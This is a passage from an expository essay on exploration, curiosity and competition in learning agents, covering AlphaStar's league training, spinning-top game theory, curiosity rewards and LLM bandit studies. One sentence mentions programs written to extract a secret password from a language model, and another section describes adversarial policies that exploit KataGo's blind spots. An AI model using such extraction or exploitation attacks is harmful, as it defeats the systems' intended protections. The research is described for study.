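where p is a positive number that controls how strongly training concentrates on the hardest opponents. Suppose p is 2 and the agent beats three opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. It then plays about 1% of its games against the first, 28% against the second and 71% against the third. The agent has to learn to beat everyone, since a high average is no protection against a rare strategy that defeats it.

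AlphaStar's opponents also included agents whose only job was to find weaknesses. DeepMind trained three kinds of agent together in what it called a league:

- Main agents, which were to become the final players, trained against themselves and all past players.
- Main exploiters trained against the main agents. Once they won more than 70% of their games, or had trained for a set time, they saved a copy in the league and went back to their starting point.
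- League exploiters trained against all past players, looking for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. After saving a copy, each had a one-in-four chance of starting over.

An exploiter could specialize in one trick without being a good all-round player, and the main agents then had to learn to deal with it. Unlike the main agents, which never reset, exploiters kept starting over, so they tried new combinations of units rapidly.

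Vinyals and colleagues measured what the exploiters contributed in a simplified setting with one map and one of the game's three races. The last column shows how well the whole league does when it can choose the best mixture of its players, which indicates how hard the league is to exploit.

| Agents in the league | Rating of the main agents | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
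| Main agents and main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| All three kinds | 1824 | 62% |

The main agents gained 284 points, which on the usual Elo scale corresponds to winning about 84% of games against a player at the lower rating. Rivals helped much more when some had the task of finding new ways to win.

An agent's rating may not show how much it has forgotten. In a related test, an agent trained by plain self-play reached a rating of 1519, close to the 1540 of an agent that also trained against past players. But against whichever past version beat it most often, the self-play agent won only 46% of games on average over the course of training, while the other agent won 71%.

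In the full league, the main agents improved steadily over 44 days, and the best mixture of players was mostly recent ones. This suggests the league was not cycling. The main exploiters did worse as training went on, which fits the idea that the main agents had fewer weaknesses left to find. But the armies the agents built kept changing, so the league had not settled on one way of playing.

### What competition could not discover

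Competition rewarded AlphaStar for finding new strategies but did little to help it find them. If an agent that fights well with ground units builds a few aircraft and handles them badly, it loses more games. To benefit from aircraft, it would have to carry out thousands of steps correctly before it had learned any of them, and random variation is very unlikely to produce such a sequence. StarCraft II is deceptive in much the same way as the mazes used to test novelty search.

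DeepMind solved this problem with records of human games. Every agent first learned to imitate human players. Later training penalized agents for straying too far from human play and sometimes rewarded the main agents for following a strategy taken from a human game. In the simplified setting, an agent trained without any human data reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. The agent that used all of the human data reached 1540. So the main source of variety was the earlier exploration of human players, and training in the league selected the strategies that worked against other agents.

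### The spinning top

In an influential paper, *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that agents need fewer varied opponents as they get stronger. They distinguish skill, where a better player beats a worse one, from style, where players of similar skill can beat one another in a cycle. They propose that such games are shaped like a spinning top, with skill as the height and the number of styles that form cycles as the width. The top is narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to lose to everybody, widest in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play.

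The middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each of which beats the next. In their proof, hypothetical players use their early moves to signal their strategies to each other, then play to win or lose depending on which strategy they face. Sensible people don't play like this, but a learning algorithm that looks for any way to beat its last opponent could cycle through a vast number of such strategies.

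The account also explains how a varied set of opponents leads to progress. Suppose a game has three styles at the same skill level, and each beats one of the others, as in rock, paper, scissors. An agent that trains against only one style can win by switching to the style that beats it. If the agent has to beat all three, it needs a better strategy, because no style at that level can do so. Once it reaches a level with fewer styles, it needs fewer opponents to keep improving.

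To test this, Czarnecki and colleagues collected about 1,000 players for each of several games, mostly by varying the strength of standard search programs. Games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a tiny board had the expected shape. The researchers then simulated training against a group of opponents of fixed size. At each step, they replaced the oldest opponent with the weakest player that could beat the current group on average. With small groups, training went round in cycles. Once the group exceeded a certain size, which differed by game, training nearly always reached the strongest players.

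Records of human games also fit the account. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape, and players had more difficulty improving at ratings where cycles were common. In Chinese chess, *JiangJun* (2023) found the most cycles at middle ratings.

The evidence for StarCraft II is less clear, partly because the players studied came from AlphaStar's training instead of a broad sample of strategies. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) reports that the number of cycles in the AlphaStar data correlates strongly with the players' strength, unlike in games such as Hex.

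An agent can be much better than any human without having reached the narrow part of the top. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained specifically against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent did not play Go well in the ordinary sense, but it won more than 97% of its games by leading KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts could learn to do the same without a computer. KataGo remained vulnerable even after further training against such attacks.

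The attack on KataGo used positions that its strong training opponents were unlikely to reach. A perfect Go player would not have been vulnerable to it. An agent can therefore stop learning anything useful from its usual opponents long before it has fixed all its weaknesses.

### Rivals that write programs

Language models change this kind of training because they start with knowledge of many strategies. When Dharna and colleagues had a language model write the programs for both sides of the pursuit game Car Tag, the model used methods from across computer science. The best pursuers searched through possible future moves, while the best evaders used simple rules, such as predicting the pursuer's path and turning away from it.

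As a control, Dharna and colleagues also had the model rewrite programs without seeing how they had performed. This version explored less, but its best pursuer still beat some of the human designs. The best programs from the various methods did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned good solutions from textbooks and published code. If so, competition could add little in this game. In their other test, where programs were written to get a secret password out of a language model, seeing the results of earlier attempts made a large difference.

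The version of the method that searched only for new strategies covered many possibilities but had trouble producing good evaders, while the version that searched only for improvement covered fewer. Competition provided a measure of quality in both cases, and variety came mainly from explicitly searching for new strategies.

In Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, a language model writes programs for a match of 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors.

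Each new program has to do well against the best mixture of the earlier ones. Choosing moves at random is safe in this game, but it gains nothing against opponents with predictable habits. Hennes and colleagues tested the resulting programs against 43 programs from past competitions, many of which have such habits.

When an evolutionary search refined the programs, they averaged 50 points per match and lost about 25 to their worst opponent. With a simpler method, which revised a program only while it was losing, they averaged 160 points and lost about 38 to their worst opponent. The margins of error on the losses are wide, so that difference may be due to chance, but the evolved programs clearly scored less against weak opponents. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak programs drop out of the mixture during training, so training stops rewarding larger wins against them. Strong rivals can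 therefore narrow what an agent learns, even when it would benefit from learning more.

Skills a model learns from rivals may also be of little use elsewhere. According to *Stratagem* (2026), language models that train only on wins and losses can pick up rules such as "King beats Queen", which help in one card game and nowhere else. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several systems in which self-play improved reasoning outside the game. It also warns that self-play can produce brittle skills, and that agents in multiplayer games may get worse as well as better during training.

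### When rivals keep creating new problems

Competition pushes agents toward a single robust strategy when one exists and each agent faces a wide range of opponents. The rock-paper-scissors example with the fourth option meets both conditions, and many Core War lineages seem to have moved slowly toward a similarly robust strategy. Exploration helps an agent find such a strategy but is worth less afterward.

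Some games have no such strategy. In Blotto, two players divide their troops among several battlefields, and any predictable division loses to some other one. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the more skilled a Blotto player is, the more strategies it has to mix. In another artificial game, the Disc game, training kept cycling no matter how many opponents they included. Even in these games, a player who knows the rules may only need to be unpredictable rather than explore. An agent needs to keep exploring only while its opponents can still find strategies it can't counter.

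Designers can keep producing such opponents by selecting for variety. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) point out that self-play is used to find the most robust player, whereas a security tester may want to know every way to break a system. Their algorithm evolves one side of a game against a fixed set of opponents, then picks a varied set of winners as opponents for the other side.

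Anne and colleagues held a tournament and chose opponents whose results ranked the other side's players differently. In a cat-and-mouse game, for example, two cats may move differently but have the most trouble with the same mice. They pose much the same challenge, so including both adds little. A cat that easily catches the mice that escape the others adds more. Across Pong, the cat-and-mouse game and a game with several pursuers and evaders, choosing opponents this way led to better and more varied players than choosing them by how they moved.

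Competition among AI systems in the real world may supply some of this variety without a designer. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark discusses Digital Red Queen and expects broad competitive pressure to produce a sustained evolution of AI systems and the software around them. The Core War results support the idea that changing rivals make programs more robust, but the pace of change fell within each run. Core War also has fixed rules and instructions, whereas real software keeps changing and new competitors can arrive with strategies that did not come from existing ones. If AI systems keep having to explore, these outside sources of novelty may be as important a cause as the rivalry.

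## Whether the exploration that survives is curiosity

Bacteria, Formula One teams and Core War programs can all keep trying new things without valuing novelty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2009 that an optimizing agent would by default explore only as long as exploring served its goals. He wanted to show that the need to explore does not imply that every intelligent agent will sometimes get bored with exploiting what it already knows.

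### The paperclip maximizer

His example is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

1. Every such agent has to divide its resources between exploring and exploiting.
2. Boredom is the human way of dividing them. An ideal agent could instead work out what each piece of research is worth.
3. The maximizer would pay for research only while it expected the research to yield more paperclips than it cost. Meanwhile, it would always use the best method it knew.
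4. Research has diminishing returns, so the maximizer would do a lot of it at first, then less and less, and would finally repeat one method over and over.
5. Humans want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake. Evolution gave them boredom because it made their ancestors explore, but they now value novelty even when it serves no further purpose, just as people enjoy sex while using birth control.

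Yudkowsky concludes that a future shaped by such an agent could be endlessly repetitive, even though the agent had handled exploration perfectly.

He counts an activity as new, roughly, if there is still something to learn from it. People get bored with playing the same level of a video game, and changing the colour of a few pixels would not help, but they don't get bored with breathing or with learning from evidence, although they do both all their lives. An agent with another definition of novelty might be satisfied with endless trivial variation, like the robots that wandered out of the opened maze.

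The fifth step is open to doubt. Some people happily play the same racing game thousands of times, though a defender of Yudkowsky could answer that every race against friends is different. Yudkowsky wondered whether older people tolerate repetition better because they have less time left to use what they discover. If so, human boredom still depends partly on the value of information.

### Boredom as a tool

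One of Yudkowsky's readers replied that boredom is useful to any efficient optimizer. The reader argued that it mainly keeps an agent from sampling the same region of possibilities repeatedly, which every good searcher avoids while most of the space is unexplored. On this view, the paperclip maximizer settles into repetition only because Yudkowsky chose an example in which nothing is eventually left to find.

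According to the same reader, Yudkowsky accepted in a 2011 recorded response that ideal agents would converge on one solution to the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, but said this would lead to a future that people would find boring and worthless. The reader complained that he gave little argument for this.

They were partly talking about different things. An efficient searcher avoids repeating an experiment when there is nothing left to learn from it, but has no reason to stop using a method that works, whereas humans get bored with both. In the two-machine bandit, a good learner that has found the better machine has no reason to leave it just for variety. The reader is right that a large unexplored space can keep an optimizer searching for a very long time, and the student reciting the digits of π showed that the search need never end. But searching for a long time, or forever,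 does not make novelty one of the agent's goals.

### Diminishing returns when rivals change the problem

Yudkowsky's maximizer has no competitors, so nobody undoes its progress. Suppose a factory, also without competitors, makes 500 paperclips a day, and no method can make more than 1,000. Each research project takes no time, uses up 10,000 paperclips and closes half the remaining gap. With 1,000 days of production left, the first project adds 250 paperclips a day, or 250,000 in all. The fifth adds about 16 a day, or 16,000 in all, which is still more than it uses up. The sixth would add only about 8,000 in all, so the factory stops after five.

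Now suppose that every 100 days a rival makes the latest improvements useless, perhaps by buying up a material they depend on, and output falls back to 500. The first project after each setback brings in 25,000 paperclips before the next setback, and the second brings in 12,500, but a third would bring in only 6,250. The factory therefore runs two projects every 100 days, or 20 instead of five over the whole period. If the setbacks come every 30 days, even the first project brings in only 7,500, and the factory does no research.

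So the fourth step of the argument can fail under competition, because returns to research need not keep diminishing if rivals keep making the agent's discoveries less useful. The conclusion about motive still holds, because the factory's only goal is still paperclips in every version of the example. If the rival disappeared, the factory would make its last few improvements and then repeat the same method from then on.

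### Competition against what agents enjoy

Competition might even remove curiosity from agents that already have it. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument about activities people value for their own sake, such as play, humour, art and conversation. These activities may have spread because they once helped people survive or attract partners, for instance by displaying intelligence that is hard to fake. Bostrom considers a future in which digital minds can copy and modify themselves, and those that use resources most efficiently come to outnumber the rest. Such minds might prove their abilities with fewer resources, and would then gain nothing from these displays. In one of his scenarios, minds hand over more and more of their work to specialized modules until what remains is highly productive but contains nobody who enjoys anything.

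Curiosity is vulnerable in the same way if it leads an agent to explore more than is useful. Suppose two lineages are equal except that one spends 1% of its resources in every generation on novelty that never benefits it, and so grows 1% less. After 1,000 generations, it is about one 23,000th the size of the other.

This calculation assumes that competition is constant and unrestrained, and that exploration never yields anything useful. A lineage with a comfortable lead could withstand a 1% loss, and a curious one might find something valuable that a more calculating one had dismissed. Selection for short-term advantage can also eliminate exploration that would be useful in the long run, as it did with the mutation rates of the Avida programs. Bostrom presents his scenarios as possibilities, and suggests that preventing them might require global coordination to change what competition rewards.

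### When selection makes exploration rewarding

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both have in mind agents that can judge well whether exploring is worthwhile. Animals often can't, and evolution seems to have made exploration itself rewarding to some of them. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), describe experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. If the animals had merely learned that exploring leads to food, their interest should have faded once food stopped following, but it lasted. Children also explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that it is useful.

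To find out when selection would produce such a preference, Singh and colleagues separated two quantities that researchers usually treat as one. Fitness measures how well an agent does at what evolution selects for or what its designer wants. Reward is the number the agent learns to maximize by trial and error. The best reward function is the one that gives the highest average fitness when the agent learns from it across a range of environments. The question is whether any reward function can do better than the obvious choice of rewarding fitness alone.

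In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, an agent moves around a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of its corners. A closed box contains food, which escapes unless the agent eats it immediately after opening the box. Fitness is the number of meals. They tested 54,000 reward functions in this setting and in a version where the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life and contained food for the next 10,000.

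The winning reward function in that version gave the agent 0.3 or 0.5 for having eaten, −0.05 for ordinary hunger and only −0.01 for being hungry just after opening a box, so opening even an empty box was better than doing nothing. The agent spent the first half of its life "playing" with the boxes, so it already knew how to reach and open them when food appeared. Some other reward functions made the agent open boxes even more often, but it ate less.

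This reward is for a specific activity, whether or not the agent learns anything from it, so it resembles a love of opening boxes more than curiosity. The second experiment comes closer. A simulated bird lives in three parallel dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random. The bird cannot see a worm until it reaches it. Its reward is

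(weight on eating) × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + (weight on novelty) × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation.

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best function found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

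The winning bird gets a reward of 0.89 for taking an action it has not taken for ten steps and only 0.147 for eating. It keeps exploring for its whole life, which suits a world where the food keeps moving. This is the clearest case in which selection for success alone made exploration rewarding in itself, although the bird is rewarded for doing what it has not done recently, whether or not it learns anything.

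### The part played by the agent's limitations

The bird needs this reward because it plans as if knowing its own position were enough to know where the food is, so it expects worms where it found them before. It also can't remember which corridors it has already checked. A bird rewarded only for eating gets stuck waiting in the wrong place.

A bird with a better memory would not need a preference for novelty. After each meal, it would know that the next worm is in one of the other two corridors, and would check the nearer one first. Singh and colleagues do not calculate how well this bird would do, but if the corridors connect only at their open ends, a simple count gives about 8.7 steps per worm. At that rate it would eat about 1,150 worms in 10,000 steps, nearly three times as many as the novelty-seeking bird.

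Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of such built-in rewards is to compensate for what an agent lacks, such as memory or time to learn. In their box experiment, rewarding fitness alone would have been enough if the agent had lived long enough in an unchanging world. They quote a similar result by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who found that an agent that fully understood how the world works would be fittest if it wanted only descendants. Since no animal has that understanding, it helps for animals to want food and sex as well. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, also presents well-designed internal rewards as a way to help limited agents achieve their designers' goals.

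A changing environment favors making the preference permanent. Designers sometimes add hints to a reward that speed up learning and lose their influence as the agent gains experience. Singh and colleagues point out that in the version of the box world without food in the first half, such a hint would help only if it lasted until the food arrived.

Researchers can also search for forms of curiosity directly. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes work by Alet and colleagues in which an outer search proposes exploration bonuses and an inner process trains an agent with each one. The method found bonuses that helped across very different tasks. Like the experiments with boxes and worms, it selects bonuses by how well agents perform with them. None of these searches includes competing agents.

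### Valuing information independently of reward

Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, a preprint without peer review, make a stronger claim for curiosity. They propose that animals explore purely to learn and that this works at least as well as exploring for the sake of reward. Their agent follows a simple rule. It seeks reward if

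last reward ≥ last information value − η,

and otherwise tries to learn as much as possible. The information value depends on how much the latest observation changed the agent's memory, whatever the information might be good for. The threshold η, which they call boredom, makes the agent ignore very small amounts of learning. If η is 0.1, for example, an agent that has just received no reward keeps exploring while each observation is worth more than 0.1 to it.

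Peterson and Verstynen compared this agent with seven others on several bandit problems. It matched or beat them overall, usually by a small margin. But on a deceptive problem, where the best option gave smaller and smaller rewards over the first 20 rounds, the curious agent did well while the others did little better than chance. In another test, the agents first learned which of 121 options was best, and that option then became the worst. The curious agent did about as well as the others or better. It was also much less sensitive to the choice of settings, which matters when nobody knows in advance how the environment will behave.

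The result depends heavily on two conjectures. The first is that reward and information are equally important for survival. The rule needs an assumption like this because it compares the two directly, although they have no natural common unit. The second is that curiosity is enough to solve any exploration problem in which learning is possible. Peterson and Verstynen acknowledge that they replaced a hard problem with a related one they can solve, and that they can't yet derive the right level of boredom for a given environment.

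Their agent can also waste effort on useless information. It would examine something like the mystery coin until the agent's memory stopped changing, even if the coin was sure to be replaced before the agent could benefit. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell discuss a well-known example in which an agent with an added reward for surprise fixates on a television showing random noise. In their analysis, the best exploration accounts for how much the information will help the agent and how good the agent's position is. An agent that could calculate both would not need a separate reward for surprise, but the calculation is often too difficult.

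### Exploring after training on reward alone

Agents can also learn to explore without any reward for novelty. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, argue that training an agent only to maximize reward can be enough if three conditions hold. The task has to recur so that information is useful later, the agent has to remember what happened, and training has to credit earlier actions for later benefits.

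They trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to predict the reward from each action and choose the action with the highest prediction. It played a bandit with three options and a game in which it had to cross a grid without falling into holes. After each episode, the environment changed with probability 1/n, so each environment lasted n episodes on average. In the scores below, 0 is random play and 1 is play with perfect knowledge.

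| Average episodes before a change (n) | Bandit, trained agent | Bandit, Thompson sampling | Grid game, trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.07 | −0.05 |

The trained agent's score also depended on how much of its history it could see. In the bandit, it scored between 0.55 and 0.79 when it could see at least the last 64 items, and −0.05 when it could see only 32. In the grid game, where episodes are longer, its score fell from 0.67 with 1,024 items to 0.12 with 256 and about zero with 64.

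Credit for later benefits mattered less than Rentschler and Roberts expected. Agents trained to maximize only the reward in the current episode still did about as well in the bandit, though their score in the grid game fell from 0.67 to 0.41. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model's predictions vary almost randomly with the details of its history, so that it behaves like Thompson sampling, but they acknowledge that they have no theory to support this explanation. If it is right, some of the exploration is a side effect of how the network makes predictions, not a result of the agent's objective.

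The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Rentschler and Roberts measure exploration mainly by the reward it leads to. When the bandit changes after every choice, no agent can beat random play on average, however much it explores, so the low score in the last row does not show that exploration has stopped. The grid game with n at 30 provides better evidence, since there they also recorded the agent's movements. The agent visited many squares at first and later kept mostly to the paths that led to the goal, though in some trials it repeatedly walked into walls or never found the goal.

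Rentschler and Roberts also trained the agents on records of random play, which already contained a wide range of actions and their results, so the agents didn't have to discover the value of exploring by themselves. Exploration is harder to learn when an agent has to give up reward to collect its own data. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) reports that when exploring lowers early reward, agents trained for total reward get stuck without learning to explore. Early reward is then a deceptive objective, like the score in the maze. The paper's method, which trains one policy to explore and another to exploit, works better.

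### Language-model agents in changing environments

Recent evidence suggests that today's language models often have only a weak habit of exploring, even though they have learned from an enormous range of text and tasks. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested models on two fixed bandits, one in which both options gave a reward 25% of the time and one in which the options gave a reward 75% and 25% of the time. The models learned slowly from results and explored too little in both. Making their output more random changed how their behaviour looked but did not lead them to seek information. Sticking with one option in the first bandit loses nothing, since both are equally good, so that result shows a rigid habit more than a harmful mistake.

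Training language models on bandits improves their performance, but perhaps not by making them explore more. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), researchers trained models either to imitate an expert's choices or to maximize various rewards. The trained models also did well in games six times as long as those in training, and in games with other kinds of payoff. The improvement came with more sophisticated exploitation. A greedy policy can be good enough in many fixed bandits, so training on them may teach a model little about what to do when the best option changes.

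Tests with changing rules show a related weakness. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents have to discover which factors affect an outcome and notice when the rules change. A new factor may replace an old one, or an existing factor's effect may reverse. In 17.7% of episodes, the agents noticed both replacements but missed the reversal, compared with 4.1% in which they noticed the reversal but missed a replacement. *AdaExploreBench* attributes much of the difficulty to assumptions that agents never question. An agent that is sure of a rule has no reason to test it, and without tests it finds no evidence that the rule has changed.

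More exploration would not always help. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, examined agents that carry out computer tasks by typing commands. Their program, AGNI, finds an assumption behind a successful attempt, such as where a resource is located, and changes the environment so that it no longer holds. The task remains solvable, but the agents did much worse. They often came across evidence of the change but did not work out what had caused it or revise their plan.

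In these tests, the experimenters made the changes, and no rival was trying to exploit the agents' rigidity. Companies that deploy such agents against competitors would have a reason to train the rigidity out. The results still count against the idea that a capable agent will start exploring as soon as its environment requires it.

### Three kinds of explorer

Selection or training could leave behind any of the following:

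- **Curiosity as a goal.** The agent values novelty or learning itself and will give up other things to get it. The bird that seeks out actions it has not taken recently is a simple example.
- **A learned habit of exploring.** The agent explores in situations like those in which exploring paid off during training, without working out whether it will pay this time. The agents trained by Rentschler and Roberts probably belong here.
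- **Exploration calculated case by case.** The agent estimates what the information is worth for its other goals and explores only if that exceeds the cost. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer works this way.

In familiar conditions, all three may behave alike, trying many options at first and fewer later, because even a curious agent has less left to learn. The best tests therefore remove the usual reason for exploring. Suppose a familiar option yields 0.8 per round, while a new one is equally likely to yield 1 every round or 0 every round. Trying the new option loses 0.3 on average, but gives a 50% chance of gaining an extra 0.2 in every later round. An agent that cares only about reward should try it if more than three rounds remain afterward, and never in the last round.

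An experimenter could tell the agent that this is the last round. The calculating agent then takes the familiar option. An agent that values the discovery itself at 0.4 still tries the new option, but would refuse if the familiar one yielded 0.95, because it would then give up 0.45 by trying the new one. An agent with a fixed habit tries the new option about as often as it did in training, whatever the experimenter says about the number of rounds. If its training included games with a known last round, it may have learned to stop exploring at the end, so the test has to use a situation that the training did not cover. The experimenter could also vary how long information stays accurate. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) uses two suitable bandit tasks, one with two options that stay the same for ten rounds and one with four options that drift.

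Continued exploration in the last round is not conclusive either. A calculating agent may doubt that the game is over, or expect the information to be useful somewhere else. The experimenter could make the information clearly useless, for example by letting the agent learn the combination of a lock that has already been destroyed. The experimenter could also stop rewarding exploration for a long time while the agent continues to learn. A habit should then fade, as an animal's learned interest in a signal for food fades when the food stops coming, while curiosity as a goal should last. With an AI system, this works only if the further training does not change its goals.

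Peterson and Verstynen predict that curious animals should explore in the same way whether or not a reward is present, make predictable exploratory choices, and have distinct periods of exploring and exploiting. Only the first prediction clearly separates curiosity from calculation, because an agent that follows the Gittins index also makes predictable choices, and a planner may well explore first and exploit afterward.

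The distinction also affects whether an agent that could redesign itself would keep its boredom. An agent that used boredom only as a rule of thumb would have no reason to keep it after learning to calculate the value of information directly. An agent that valued novelty as a goal would have a reason to keep that preference, because it would bring about less novelty without it. But under strong competition, an agent that kept the preference might be outcompeted by agents without it, as Bostrom feared.

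None of these tests would show whether a curious agent feels anything. The simulated bird would keep looking for something different even if the worms ran out, which is how an agent with curiosity as a goal should behave. But its whole motivation is a formula with two weights, and few people would take its persistence as evidence that it gets bored.
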